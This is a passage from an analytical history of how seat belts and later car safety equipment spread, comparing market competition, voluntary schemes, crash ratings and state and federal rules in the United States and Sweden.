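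General Motors gave way within months and was offering belts as an option by late autumn 1955. Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* confirms that the 1956 Chevrolet had them, without much promotion. This is better evidence for the power of competition than Ford's sales figures, because Ford's advertising had changed the policy of a much larger rival. The concession was small, however, since General Motors could list belts in its catalogue and still advertise speed. Gringhuis quotes a Chevrolet advertisement that presented up to 225 horsepower as a way to gain "extra seconds of safety".

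### Bad belts and expensive labour

Customers who wanted a belt also had to find a good one. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, failed 26 of the 39 brands in its 1956 tests, which a Cornell laboratory had devised. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. The failed belts included some sold as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards.

The United States had no standard for car belts when most of these products were designed. The American Standards Association called a meeting in November 1954 to write one, and most of those present supported the project. The manufacturers' association objected that the Society of Automotive Engineers was already working on the subject, although it admitted the work would not be finished until the late 1950s. The standards association then dropped the project. The engineers' society published recommendations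 in November 1955, sooner than predicted, but no company had to follow them.

Without a standard, buyers could not tell a strong belt from a weak one, because both looked like a strip of webbing with a buckle. A careful manufacturer therefore had trouble charging more for better stitching, and each belt that snapped damaged the reputation of all the others. The problem grew as more companies began making belts. Ronan counts about eight belt makers in the year before Ford's campaign and 125 after car companies began to offer belts. Time's *Autos The Belts Have Fastened*, an article from the early 1960s, gives a lower figure of 84, which may mean that many of the newcomers had already left the business. One of the remaining companies claimed that its belts could hold 6,000 pounds, but in tests they snapped in a 15-mile-an-hour collision.

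Installation could cost more than the belts. A mechanic needed two to three hours to drill through the floor of the car and bolt an anchor to a reinforcing plate underneath, while avoiding the fuel lines and exhaust. Ford's dealers charged $12 to install a pair of belts that sold for $9, and Chrysler and American Motors dealers charged $10 for installation. It is unclear whether the $9 already covered installation on a new car. Ronan also reports a price of about $30 for a pair of Ford belts, installed, so some customers evidently paid far more than the brochure price.

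Owners could fit belts themselves, but on the 1956 Chevrolet and Buick the belt passed over sharp metal edges at the base of the seat. Unless the owner bent or cut the metal away, the edges could slice through the webbing in a crash.

Much of this expense arose only because the manufacturer had not built the car to take belts. Putting an anchor in the floor on the assembly line takes far less work than drilling through a finished car. By leaving belts out, manufacturers made them more expensive to add later, and then pointed to how few people added them.

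### What a free design could have changed

Volvo's belt arrived three years after Ford gave up its campaign. Its chest strap would have dealt best with Chayne's medical objection. An easier buckle might also have won over some people who found belts a nuisance.

Volvo's design would have done less to improve quality. The belts that failed in 1956 had weak buckles, stitching and brackets, which a better strap layout would not have fixed. Lap belt makers also had free technical guidance from the US civil aviation authority, which had published a standard for aircraft belts in 1950. It required the assembled belt to hold at least 3,000 pounds. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors chose to meet this standard in 1955. The makers of the weak belts could have done the same, but nothing required them to.

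Even with a free design, a manufacturer had to pay for the webbing and the labour, and both probably cost more for a three-point belt than for a lap belt. It would still have had to charge customers extra for something its rivals left out. The trade paper *Automotive News* wrote in 1955 that a company would need courage to stand alone in offering belts.

No company would have been at a disadvantage if every manufacturer had fitted belts at once. At Ford's cost, two front belts would have added about $10 a car, or $61 million across the 6.1 million cars of 1956. The manufacturers could have agreed to do this, but their own committee had advised against belts altogether. In November 1955 a delegate to the American Medical Association's meeting in Boston proposed asking the President for federal safety standards instead. In 1966 Congress passed a law providing for such standards.

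## How equipment rules put belts into cars

When Congress acted in 1966, many states already required belts in new cars, and manufacturers had made front lap belts standard a year or two earlier. The federal rule required belts in every seat of every new car, and later amendments replaced the lap belt with the three-point belt.

### The state laws

The first equipment rule in Kahane's account is a 1961 Wisconsin law that required lap belts at the two outer front seats of all new cars sold in the state. New York required only anchorages, the strengthened points where an owner could bolt a belt. Owners then did not have to pay a mechanic to drill through the floor, but they still had to buy the belts. By 1964 about half the states had such laws.

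American manufacturers made front lap belts standard in all their new cars by 1964 or 1965, including those sold in states without a law. The cost of building two versions of each car probably helps explain why. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars a year, half of them in states that require belts, and that belts cost $10 a car (these figures are invented). Leaving belts out of the other 50,000 cars saves $500,000. But the company must then keep two sets of stock, and a dealer who runs short in a state that requires belts cannot take a car without them from a neighboring state. If more states pass laws and only 25,000 cars can go without belts, the saving falls to $250,000, while the cost of keeping two versions hardly falls. Once enough states require belts, it is cheaper to put them in every car.

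The dates fit this explanation but do not prove it, since more customers may have wanted belts by then anyway.

### Federal rules before 1966

The federal government first regulated the quality of belts. The U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing in 1961 or 1962 on a bill to set standards for belts sold to the public. Witnesses came from the American Medical Association, the Public Health Service and a belt manufacturer. Congress passed a law on belt quality in 1963, and the Department of Commerce then wrote a standard. These measures addressed the problem that buyers could not tell weak belts from strong ones, but they did not require anyone to put belts in cars.

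The federal government was also a large buyer of cars. In 1964 Congress told the government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, to set safety standards for the cars it bought. A manufacturer could ignore these standards if it was willing to lose the government's business. The standards first applied to 1967 models, so they don't explain why front lap belts had become standard equipment by 1965.

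They probably had more influence on the federal rules that followed. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later described the first federal safety standards as essentially adapted from earlier government standards. Dubbin says the belt rule was modeled on the laws of 32 states. The regulators could have drawn on both.

### The 1966 Act and the first standard

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law in September 1966. It banned the sale of new cars that did not meet federal safety standards and stopped states from keeping different standards for the same equipment. It gave the Secretary of Commerce until 31 January 1967 to issue the first standards and told him to base them on existing ones. With less than five months, regulators had little chance to develop a better belt than the ones already on sale.

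The Commerce Department proposed the standards in December 1966, and the government's official journal, the Federal Register (1967), published them on 3 February. Three concerned belts. Standard 208 specified which seats needed belts, Standard 209 set requirements for belt quality, and Standard 210 covered the anchorages. The government adopted Standard 209 from the earlier Commerce Department standard, according to NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*, a later notice about belt quality.

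The quality rule, Standard 209, took effect first. It applied to belts made after 28 February 1967, according to *FMVSS Interpretation* (Haddon, 1967), a letter from the head of the new safety agency to a belt industry group. Standard 208 took effect on 1 January 1968 and required either a Type 1 belt (lap) or a Type 2 belt (lap and shoulder) at every seating position in a new passenger car.

NHTSA told an enquirer in 1967 that, under the rule, an ordinary four-door sedan with undivided seats needed six lap belts. The two outer front seats also needed shoulder belts if a person's head could hit the windshield header, the part of the frame above the glass. The regulators tested this with a dummy in a stationary car. If a lap belt alone kept the dummy's head away from the header, the manufacturer could leave out the shoulder belt.

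Most new cars received front shoulder belts in 1968, but manufacturers could supply them as a second belt with its own buckle. The standard did not require a reel to take up the slack, a warning for unfastened belts, or a crash test of the whole car, and it did not require anyone to wear a belt. It left out vans, pickup trucks and other light trucks until July 1971. Extending it to them changed little at first because most had come with lap belts since 1968 or earlier, according to Kahane.

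### From two belts to one

Volkswagen met the 1968 rule with a one-piece three-point belt, and Audi, BMW and Mercedes apparently did the same. American manufacturers, and apparently Japanese ones, installed separate lap and shoulder belts. They could have used Bohlin's design for free, but they already had lap belts in production, and adding a second strap was probably the smaller change.

The separate shoulder belt did little good because few people used it. It was awkward and uncomfortable, and only about 15 to 25% of the people who fastened their lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt.

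How much this cost them depends on how well a lap belt works alone. Comparing death rates among belted and unbelted people is misleading, because careful drivers have milder crashes and are also more likely to wear belts. Kahane therefore compared the driver with the front passenger in the same car, using fatal crashes from 1975 to 1985. When neither wore a belt, 18,990 drivers and 20,707 passengers died, a ratio of 0.917. When only the driver wore a lap belt, 177 drivers and 274 passengers died, a ratio of 0.646. The unbelted passenger shows how dangerous the crashes were, so the belt's effect on the driver's risk is:

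1 − 0.646/0.917 = 30%

Averaging this result with three similar comparisons gave a reduction of 27% for lap belts in front seats. The reduction was 43% in rollovers but 22% in frontal crashes.

A lap-and-shoulder belt cuts the risk by about 45%. If a fifth of the people who buckled up in a car with separate belts fastened both, and both together worked as well as a three-point belt, their average reduction was:

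0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 27% = about 31%

Joining the lap and shoulder straps made buckling up nearly 50% more effective, without persuading anyone new to buckle up. People used three-point belts at least as often as they had used lap belts.

Regulators reached the one-piece belt in stages. The table gives the dates on which the main requirements took effect, all from Kahane.

| Date | Requirement for new vehicles |
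|---|---|
| 1 January 1968 | Cars: lap belts at all seats, and front shoulder belts if the head could reach the header |
| 1 July 1971 | Light trucks and vans: the 1968 requirement |
| 1 January 1972 | Cars: shoulder belts at all outer front seats, with retractors and a warning for unfastened belts |
| 1 September 1973 | Cars: one-piece three-point belts at the outer front seats |
| 1 January 1976 | Most light trucks and vans: one-piece three-point belts at the outer front seats |
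| 11 December 1989 | Cars: lap-and-shoulder belts at the outer rear seats |

From 1972 manufacturers could install automatic protection, such as air bags, instead of the ordinary front belts. The 1973 amendment also introduced the ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

All new American cars had the one-piece belt in their front seats starting with the 1974 models, fifteen years after Volvo introduced the belt in Sweden and eleven after it brought the belt to the United States.

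Manufacturers fitted three-point belts in the rear seats of most cars only when a rule requiring them was on the way or in force. In the 1987 model year, more than 90% of new cars and light trucks still had only lap belts at the outer rear seats, although every manufacturer had been fitting three-point belts in front for years. In cars, rear lap belts reduced deaths by 32% overall but had no net effect in frontal crashes, because the abdominal injuries they caused offset their benefit.

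### Bohlin's study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo attributes much of the belt's acceptance to *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases with Emphasis on Occupant Restraint* (Bohlin, 1967), a study that Bohlin presented in the United States. It covered more than 28,000 accidents and 37,511 people in front seats. The accidents involved mainly "two cars only", which probably means two Volvo models. Almost all the cars had three-point belts, but only 26% of the belts were in use.

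Unbelted people died at all speeds, while no belted person died in an accident below 60 miles an hour. The belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury. It completely prevented people from being thrown out of the car. The belt itself caused slight injuries, mostly bruises and single broken ribs.

Newspapers made the result look stronger. The Press' *Value of Belts* (1968), a New Zealand newspaper report, gives the range as 40 to 90%, which leaves out cases where the belt made little or no difference. It also gives counts that help show how strong the evidence was. Three of the 51 people who died had worn belts, apparently too loosely, and 73 of the 496 people with serious injuries had worn them.

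If 26% of the people in front seats wore belts, about 9,750 were belted and 27,760 were not. The rate of serious injury was then 0.75% among belted people, about half the 1.52% among the others. The same calculation gives an 82% reduction in deaths, but only three belted people died, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 50% to more than 95%. The newspaper's counts also cover 42,813 people, more than the roughly 37,500 in front seats, so they may include passengers in the back, few of whom wore belts. That would make the front belts seem more effective than they were.

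For the same reason, the study could show only that deaths of belted people below 60 miles an hour were rare, not that a belted person was safe at those speeds. People who chose to wear belts may also have driven more carefully, and belt use rose with age.

Bohlin's later estimates of the belt's overall effect were lower than the figure of about 50% or more he gave in 1967. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin, 1977) gives 32% for a study of about 1,500 accidents reported in 1973, and 24% for about 5,000 accidents from 1974 to 1976. He attributed the drop to the studies rather than to the belt. The later ones included a larger share of severe crashes and counted even the slightest bruise, which a belt does little to prevent and may cause. For serious injuries in the last study he gives 68%, but the injury rates printed beside that figure, 1.5% for belted and 3.6% for unbelted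 people, work out at 58%, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

Bohlin's 1967 report did not inspire the American belt rule, although Volvo tells the report's story under the heading "Volvo survey convinced the world". Regulators proposed Standard 208 in December 1966 and published the final version on 3 February 1967. The publisher's catalogue dates the report to 1 February 1967, too late to affect the proposal, and Bohlin presented it at the Eleventh Stapp Car Crash Conference that October.

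Bohlin makes a narrower claim. He says that "as far as I understand" his report played a decisive role in the American authorities' decision, after the rule came out, to keep its shoulder belt requirement. He also believed that the report influenced Australia's decision to make people wear belts. In his 1981 history, he says only that it received "substantial attention" from rule makers in both countries.

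This is plausible for the United States, because the report appeared in the months before the rule took effect and few other studies covered so many three-point belts. But the claim comes from Bohlin, who invented the belt and worked for Volvo, which sold it, and he names no official or document that confirms the claim. The evidence was also more mixed than Volvo's account suggests. The Press mentions a British report that found little difference between three-point and diagonal belts. In 1976 a Dutch road safety institute found too little difference between lap and three-point belts to justify preferring either. Bohlin replied that the Dutch study had too few severe injuries to compare and had probably included many badly designed three-point belts. Kahane's later figures for lap belts support him.

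### Rules in other countries

South Australia required belts in new cars from 1967, the United States from 1968, and West Germany from 1974. Sweden's requirement came ten years after Volvo made three-point belts standard, according to Bohlin, who calls Swedish belt legislation an echo of what Volvo had already done.

Sweden also offers the best evidence that competition spread belts. Bohlin writes that Volvo's 1959 decision had a "pushing" effect on its competitors and encouraged owners to add belts to cars that came without them. He was praising his own employer, but the claim is plausible because many Swedish buyers already wanted belts. Most of those competitors kept using diagonal belts for years, so competition spread belts in general faster than it spread the best design.

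### What a common rule does to competition

When a rule requires every manufacturer to fit belts, they all have to pay for them, so none can undercut the others by leaving them out.

The rule also removes the fear that belts make a car look dangerous. A buyer who sees belts in only one make may wonder what is wrong with it, but has no reason to suspect a particular car when every make has them. Manufacturers can also order belts in much larger numbers, which normally lowers the price of each one.

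Belts still cost money when every company has to install them. The industry may sell slightly fewer cars, because some people will keep their old car or buy a used one without belts. The rule also costs some companies more than others. Redesigning a car body to hold the anchorages might cost $1 million whether a company sells 20,000 cars or a million, which works out to $50 a car for the small company and $1 for the large one. A company such as Volvo, which had already done the work, gains an advantage when its rivals have to catch up.

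A rule also has to cover everyone who competes for the same buyers. Under the state laws, a dealer just outside Wisconsin could still sell a car without belts. The 1968 standard closed that gap by covering every new passenger car sold in the country, including imports.

But a rule that applies to every company gives companies no reason to do more than it requires. If customers will not pay for a better belt, a company that exceeds the standard takes on a cost that its rivals avoid, just as it would have before the rule. This is probably why lap belts lasted so long in the rear seats. Regulators had to keep raising the standard, and each change took time to write and applied only to new cars.

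### How long a rule for new cars takes

The 1968 standard did not require owners to add belts to cars already on the road. In a town with 1,000 cars that each last exactly twelve years, owners replace about 83 cars a year. If no car in the town has belts when the rule begins, half the town's cars will have them after six years, and all will after twelve.

Real cars do not all last equally long. Some crash in their first year, and others still run after twenty. At the other extreme, one car in twelve might leave the road each year regardless of its age. The share of cars with belts after t years is then:

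1 − (11/12)^t

| Years after the rule | Every car lasts twelve years | One in twelve leaves each year, at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 25% | 23% |
| 6 | 50% | 41% |
| 9 | 75% | 54% |
| 12 | 100% | 65% |
| 20 | 100% | 82% |

The real figures lie between the two columns, because people are more likely to scrap old cars than new ones, but some old cars survive. The change on the road is also faster because people drive new cars more than old ones, which makes new cars a larger share of traffic than of the fleet, and because a growing town adds new cars without scrapping old ones.

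If all new American cars had front lap belts from 1965, a quarter of the fleet in the first column would already have had them when Standard 208 took effect in 1968. Few cars had the one-piece belt before the rule of September 1973. By December 1984, when New York's wearing law began, the one-piece belt would have reached about 94% of cars if every car lasted twelve years, and about 62% if cars left the road at random. This belt, designed in 1959, took about a quarter of a century to reach most American front seats, even with a free design and, from 1973, a binding rule.

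Estimates of lives saved show the same slow growth. In a conference paper on his evaluation, Kahane calculates how many more people would have died each year if cars had kept 1960 technology and nobody had worn a belt. Safety equipment saved an estimated 509 lives in 1967, the last year before the federal standards. The estimate rose to 1,447 in 1970, 3,058 in 1975 and 4,040 in 1978 as newer cars replaced older ones.

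These totals include better steering columns, brakes and door locks as well as belts, so they do not measure the belt rule alone.

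## Where safety equipment spread without a requirement

Sweden did not require seat belts in new cars until the 1969 model year, but drivers there bought them long before that. By 1961, more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had belts, according to the German patent office, the DPMA. Several later safety devices also became common before any law required them. Safety equipment in cars can therefore spread without a legal requirement, though governments had some part in nearly all of these cases.

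### Sweden before 1969

The DPMA gives no source for its figure, but the figure is credible because it fits the Swedish road authority's estimate that more than 60% of all cars on the road had front belts in 1962. New cars alone could hardly have produced that share. If half the cars on Swedish roads in 1962 dated from 1958 or later (an invented figure), and three-quarters of those had belts when new, those belted cars would make up only 38% of all cars. The owners of older cars must have bought the remaining belts themselves.

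Volvo's decision to make belts standard explains only part of this demand. The diagonal belt was still the most common type, and Volvo had dropped it from its front seats in 1959, so other manufacturers and accessory makers must have supplied many of the belts.

Vattenfall, the state power company, had started earlier than Volvo. Its staff used about 15,000 vehicles, of which the company owned about 1,500, and they had more and more travel accidents in 1953 and 1954. In 1956 the company began fitting belts in its own vehicles. An employer with thousands of people on the road can be sure that some of them will crash each year, and it loses their work when they are hurt, so it has a reason to buy belts. A private driver may not feel the same need, because one person can assume that the crash will happen to somebody else.

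Vattenfall also helped persuade Volvo. Stig Lindgren, a chief surgeon who advised the power company's vehicle safety group, knew Gunnar Engellau, who became head of Volvo in 1956. Lindgren suggested belts to him, and Engellau supported the work from then on. The press, television and motoring organisations then promoted belts to the public, partly through live crash demonstrations. Neither Bohlin nor Vattenfall mentions insurers.

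Swedish buyers could also find out which belts were good. Under the voluntary approval scheme of 1958, testers strapped a 132-pound dummy to a cart, ran the cart into a barrier at 25 miles an hour and stopped it within three inches. The authority approved the first four belts that August, but it did not approve any lap belts. Bohlin thinks the scheme helped clear poor designs from the market. American buyers had no such guide in 1956, when most of the brands that Consumers Union tested failed.

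Sweden did not require anyone to fit a belt in these years, and neither history mentions a threat to make belts compulsory. But the state was heavily involved, since it owned Vattenfall and tested belts. The later requirement mainly changed the kind of belt fitted. From the 1969 model year, front seats needed an approved three-point belt, which few makes besides Volvo had offered in the early 1960s.

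Many Swedes also wore their belts. Just before the wearing law of 1 January 1975, the rate in recent Volvos was 70%. Bohlin reports that belt use in Volvos was 10 to 35% higher than in the average Swedish car. If he means percentage points, the average rate was between 35 and 60%. Bohlin worked for Volvo and the range is wide, but even 35% is more than double the American rate of about 14%.

### Peltzman's argument about American cars

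In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that the market was supplying safety devices before the federal rules. If he was right, comparing cars built before and after Standard 208 overstates the rule's effect, because it counts belts that buyers would have received anyway. His argument about supply does not depend on his better-known claim that drivers take more risks in safer cars.

Kahane estimates how many new cars had each device in each model year. The table shows the last years before the federal standards and the first year under them.

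| Model year | Front belts of any kind | Rear lap belts | Dual brake cylinders | Energy-absorbing steering | Front three-point belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1962 | 50% | 20% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1964 | 80% | 40% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1965 | 100% | 50% | 7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1966 | 100% | 75% | 54% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1967 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0.7% |
| 1968 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |

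Dual brake cylinders keep part of the brakes working if the other part fails, and an energy-absorbing steering column gives way in a crash instead of spearing the driver. On these figures, Peltzman was right that much of the equipment was in cars before it was required. Every new car had front belts three years before Standard 208 took effect, and rear belts and dual brakes one year before.

Critics reply that state laws and the threat of federal regulation lay behind this supply. They can point to state belt laws, which began in 1961, and to the federal government's purchasing standards for its own cars, which applied from the 1967 models. Energy-absorbing steering was in no cars in 1966, 63% in 1967 and all of them in 1968. Customer demand rarely spreads an option that fast, and the dates match the purchasing standards and then the federal rules. Dual brakes fit this explanation less well,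 because they reached 54% of cars a year before the purchasing standards applied. Manufacturers either wanted them for other reasons or expected the standards.

The figures for front lap belts cannot settle the dispute. They rise by exactly 15 percentage points a year from 1960 to 1964, which suggests that somebody filled them in by drawing a straight line between a few known values. A sudden jump after the first state laws would not show up in them. Belts had probably been spreading before those laws, since no more than 5 to 7% of buyers got them in 1956 and about 20% did in 1960. But nobody knows whether that growth would have continued to 100% or stopped once everyone who wanted a belt had one.

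The three-point belt is a better test, because the early state laws did not require it. Although the design was free, fewer than 1% of new cars had it in 1967, four years after Volvo brought it to the United States. The share then rose to 25–28% under the first federal standard, stayed there for five years, and reached 100% in the 1974 model year, when the law required the one-piece belt. Kahane evidently counts cars with separate lap and shoulder straps as lap belt cars.

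The share hardly moved between 1969 and 1973. A defender of Peltzman could answer that four years is a short time and that lap belts also began slowly, which is fair for 1967 but does not explain those later years.

In his conference paper, Kahane finds "Not much effect before the FMVSS", the federal safety standards. By his estimate, safety equipment prevented 1.25% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in 1967, and 10% in 1978. This is weaker evidence against Peltzman than it looks, because the 1967 figure would have been small even if manufacturers had fitted all the equipment by choice. Most cars on the road that year were several years old, and most people did not wear their belts.

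### Stability control and pretensioners

Two devices from the 1990s allow a cleaner comparison because only one became compulsory. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, which helps it go where the driver steers. A 2007 US rule required it from the 2012 model year. Pretensioners tighten a seat belt as a crash begins, and load limiters then let the belt give slightly so that it presses less hard on the chest. Kahane lists both among the improvements that no standard required.

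| Model year | New cars with stability control | New cars with pretensioners and load limiters |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| 1999 | 1.9% | 13.8% |
| 2000 | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 2001 | 7.2% | 49.9% |
| 2002 | 8.0% | 55.1% |
| 2003 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| 2004 | 12.5% | 70.6% |
| 2005 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| 2006 | 19.8% | 99.6% |
| 2007 | 20.2% | 100% |
| 2008 | 30.0% | 100% |
| 2009 | 36.1% | 100% |
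| 2010 | 74.9% | 100% |
| 2011 | 88.7% | 100% |
| 2012 | 100% | 100% |

The share of new cars with stability control rose 20 percentage points in the nine years before the rule and 80 in the five years after it. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 31% in 2012. That estimate is probably too low, since new equipment often spreads faster once it is cheap and familiar, and the share had already jumped in 2006. But almost half of the later gain came in 2010 alone, which suggests companies were working to a deadline.

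The delay mattered because stability control saves lives. Kahane estimates that it saved 1,362 in 2012, even though many cars on the road still lacked it. About 60% of the people saved were in pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, which the table leaves out.

Pretensioners and load limiters took about the same time to go from 10% of new cars to all of them, although no rule specifically required them. Regulation may have helped at the end. Their share rose by 20 percentage points in 2006, the same year that the share of cars with advanced air bags, which are covered by federal Standard 208, doubled to 88%. A company redesigning its air bags to meet that standard had a good opportunity to change the belts too. Still, four-fifths of new cars already had the improved belts by then.

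Cost may explain some of the difference between the two devices, since stability control needs sensors and a computer that can apply the brakes. Crash ratings probably explain some of it too.

### Crash ratings

NHTSA has published crash test results for new cars since 1979 under its New Car Assessment Program. In the frontal test, a car with belted dummies hits a barrier at 35 miles an hour. A manufacturer doesn't have to reach any particular score, but buyers can compare one make with another.

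Pretensioners and load limiters improve that score directly. Together they lowered the dummies' chest acceleration by an average of 6.6 g and their chest compression by 10.6 millimetres. Stability control doesn't help a car that is already heading straight at a wall, so a company that paid for it scored no better in this test.

The ratings seem to have worked quickly in their first years. The share of cars with changes that Kahane classes as voluntary improvements related to the ratings rose from zero in the 1981 model year to 48% in 1983 and 97% in 1986. The scores were also useful to buyers. In head-on collisions between two cars of equal weight, the belted driver of the car with the good score was about 15 to 25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with the poor one.

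This comparison shows that the scores measure safety, but it doesn't show that publishing them made manufacturers improve their cars. Manufacturers might have been working on better restraints anyway. But the ratings are the most likely cause, because manufacturers quickly improved features that the law did not require.

A published safety rating lets buyers tell good equipment from bad and gives companies something to advertise, which solves a problem that held back belt makers in the 1950s. But a rating helps only with what the test covers, and it stops helping once nearly every car has the top score.

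Someone therefore has to keep making the test harder. In late 2024, NHTSA decided to add four technologies to the program, including lane-keeping assistance and automatic braking for pedestrians, and to tighten its existing test of automatic braking, starting with the 2026 models (Federal Register, 2025). Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that the agency delayed the changes by a year after a group representing nearly all major car makers complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures. The complaint may have been reasonable, since companies can't design for a test they haven't seen. It also shows that manufacturers care about their star ratings.

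### The automatic braking commitment

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver hasn't. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to make it standard on nearly all their American vehicles by 2022. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, states that by the end of 2023 each of the 20 had it on at least 95% of its vehicles. Some may have finished after the deadline, but there was no federal rule on automatic braking until May 2024. By contrast, only a fifth of new cars had stability control when the rule requiring it arrived.

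Like a common rule, a joint promise protects a company from rivals that leave the device out, but only if everyone keeps it. If the device adds $200 to the cost of a car (an invented figure), each company could save $200 per car by quietly breaking the promise. The companies' progress reports therefore mattered as much as the promise, because anyone could use them to look up which manufacturer was late.

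Insurers had a direct interest in this device because they would otherwise pay for many of the crashes it prevents. Those payments include damage to other people's cars, which a buyer may not think about in the showroom. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, announced the commitment together with NHTSA. It also runs its own crash tests, so manufacturers have its scores to consider as well as NHTSA's.

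The commitment put the device into cars but did not specify how well it had to work, which is the subject of the later dispute. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024. From September 2029, a new car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also brake by itself when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle and up to 45 for a pedestrian.

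NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. If Americans buy about 15 million new vehicles a year, that is roughly $24 per vehicle. The cost is low partly because most of these vehicles would have some form of automatic braking even without the rule.

Manufacturers that had voluntarily fitted automatic emergency braking challenged the standard requiring it, petitioning NHTSA in June 2024. The agency's reply, Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test but rejected their other requests. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

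On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed giving most manufacturers until September 2031 to comply, and small ones until September 2032. NHTSA's administrator says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Despite that title, the change is still a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency makes a final decision.

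The trade group calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology and warns of cars that brake unpredictably. That danger is real, and Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in an American trucking magazine, mentions a federal investigation of Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they braked with nothing in the road, sometimes to a complete stop. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argues that NHTSA had already shown the standard to be feasible and had allowed five years to bring weaker systems up to it. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the pressure group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the extension an unnecessary delay.

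NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models partly support both the manufacturers and the critics. Current systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The manufacturers are right that many of today's cars would fail, though this doesn't show that they couldn't build better ones by 2029. The critics are also right that the number of cars with automatic braking is a poor guide to how many will stop for a pedestrian at night.

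### What the voluntary cases had in common

In Sweden, and with both the ratings and the braking commitment, outsiders tested or counted the equipment, and manufacturers supplied roughly what was tested or counted. Restraints improved when NHTSA published frontal crash scores. Automatic braking spread when the progress reports counted vehicles that had it, but its performance at night lagged. Sweden's approval scheme accepted the diagonal belt, which became the usual type there until the authorities changed the regulations in 1966.

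Most of this equipment also required no effort from the driver. A pretensioner works unnoticed, and automatic braking does not activate on most trips. The Swedish belts are the exception, but they had been publicized for years, and a large employer bought them for its staff.

It is harder to say how much of this spread was voluntary, because a company that expects a rule may act early to avoid a rush or to influence the rule's contents. The strongest examples of voluntary adoption are the early Swedish belts and the American pretensioners, since it seems no requirement for them was expected during most of their growth. American lap belts are a much weaker example after 1961, when states began to pass laws. Stability control had reached only a fifth of new cars before the rule.

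The braking commitment falls somewhere in between. NHTSA took part from the start and had the power to write a rule if the companies failed. Congress ordered such a rule in November 2021, before the companies' deadline. After that, a manufacturer that was behind schedule had to expect a legal requirement as well as bad publicity. The commitment might have succeeded without that pressure, but this is untested, because no group of manufacturers has made the same promise in a country whose government could not regulate them.

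## Why drivers left fitted belts unworn

By the mid-1970s most American drivers had a seat belt in their car, but for more than a decade only about 14% wore one. *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages on Observed Safety Belt Usage* (Waller, Li and colleagues, 1983) reports instead that belt use peaked at no more than 25 to 30% and then fell to between 12 and 15%. The two sets of figures probably come from different counts, but in both at least seven in ten people did not wear a belt.

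Most drivers who didn't wear their belts knew that belts save lives. *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use of Restraints* (Schwalm and Slovic, 1982) lists the reasons people gave in earlier surveys, including forgetfulness, laziness, inconvenience, discomfort, fear of being trapped and a belief that the risk was low.

### Discomfort and effort

Most buckles of the mid-1950s took about two seconds to fasten and a flick of the wrist to release, according to Ronan. The two seconds start when the driver has both ends of the belt in hand. A driver whose belt lay on the floor had to find it first, and the separate shoulder belts of 1968 added a second buckle.

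When people complained that belts were uncomfortable, Cornell's researchers answered that a driver could leave enough slack for the hips to move four inches forward. That slack would have made the belt less useful in a crash, because the body would travel four inches before the belt began to stop it. Drivers also worried about their clothes. In Consumers Union's 1956 tests, every color of every brand left some stain on the test fabric, whether dry or damp with perspiration.

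People still complained about belts after the design improved. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of devices meant to increase belt use, cites a 1978 national survey in which people who seldom wore belts called them confining, bothersome and uncomfortable. By then, new American cars had come with the one-piece three-point belt for four years, though many of the people surveyed probably still drove older cars.

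### Fears about ejection, fire and water

In the 1950s many people thought it was safer to be thrown clear of the car in a crash than to stay inside, though Cornell found the opposite in 1954. The belief may have lasted because the stories people heard about being thrown clear came from survivors.

Others feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. Cornell found that only 0.2% of vehicles caught fire after an accident that injured someone, and that 0.3% of such accidents involved submersion. Ejection was far more common and injured a fifth of crash victims. A belt could even help in a fire or underwater, because a driver who has not hit the steering wheel is more likely to be conscious and able to get out.

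The fear of a jammed buckle had some basis, since three of the 39 brands that Consumers Union tested did not release satisfactorily. That was a good reason to choose another brand, but not to ride without a belt. In the 1978 survey, more than twenty years after Cornell's report, many people who did not wear belts still believed that belts posed serious safety problems.

### The risk of a single trip

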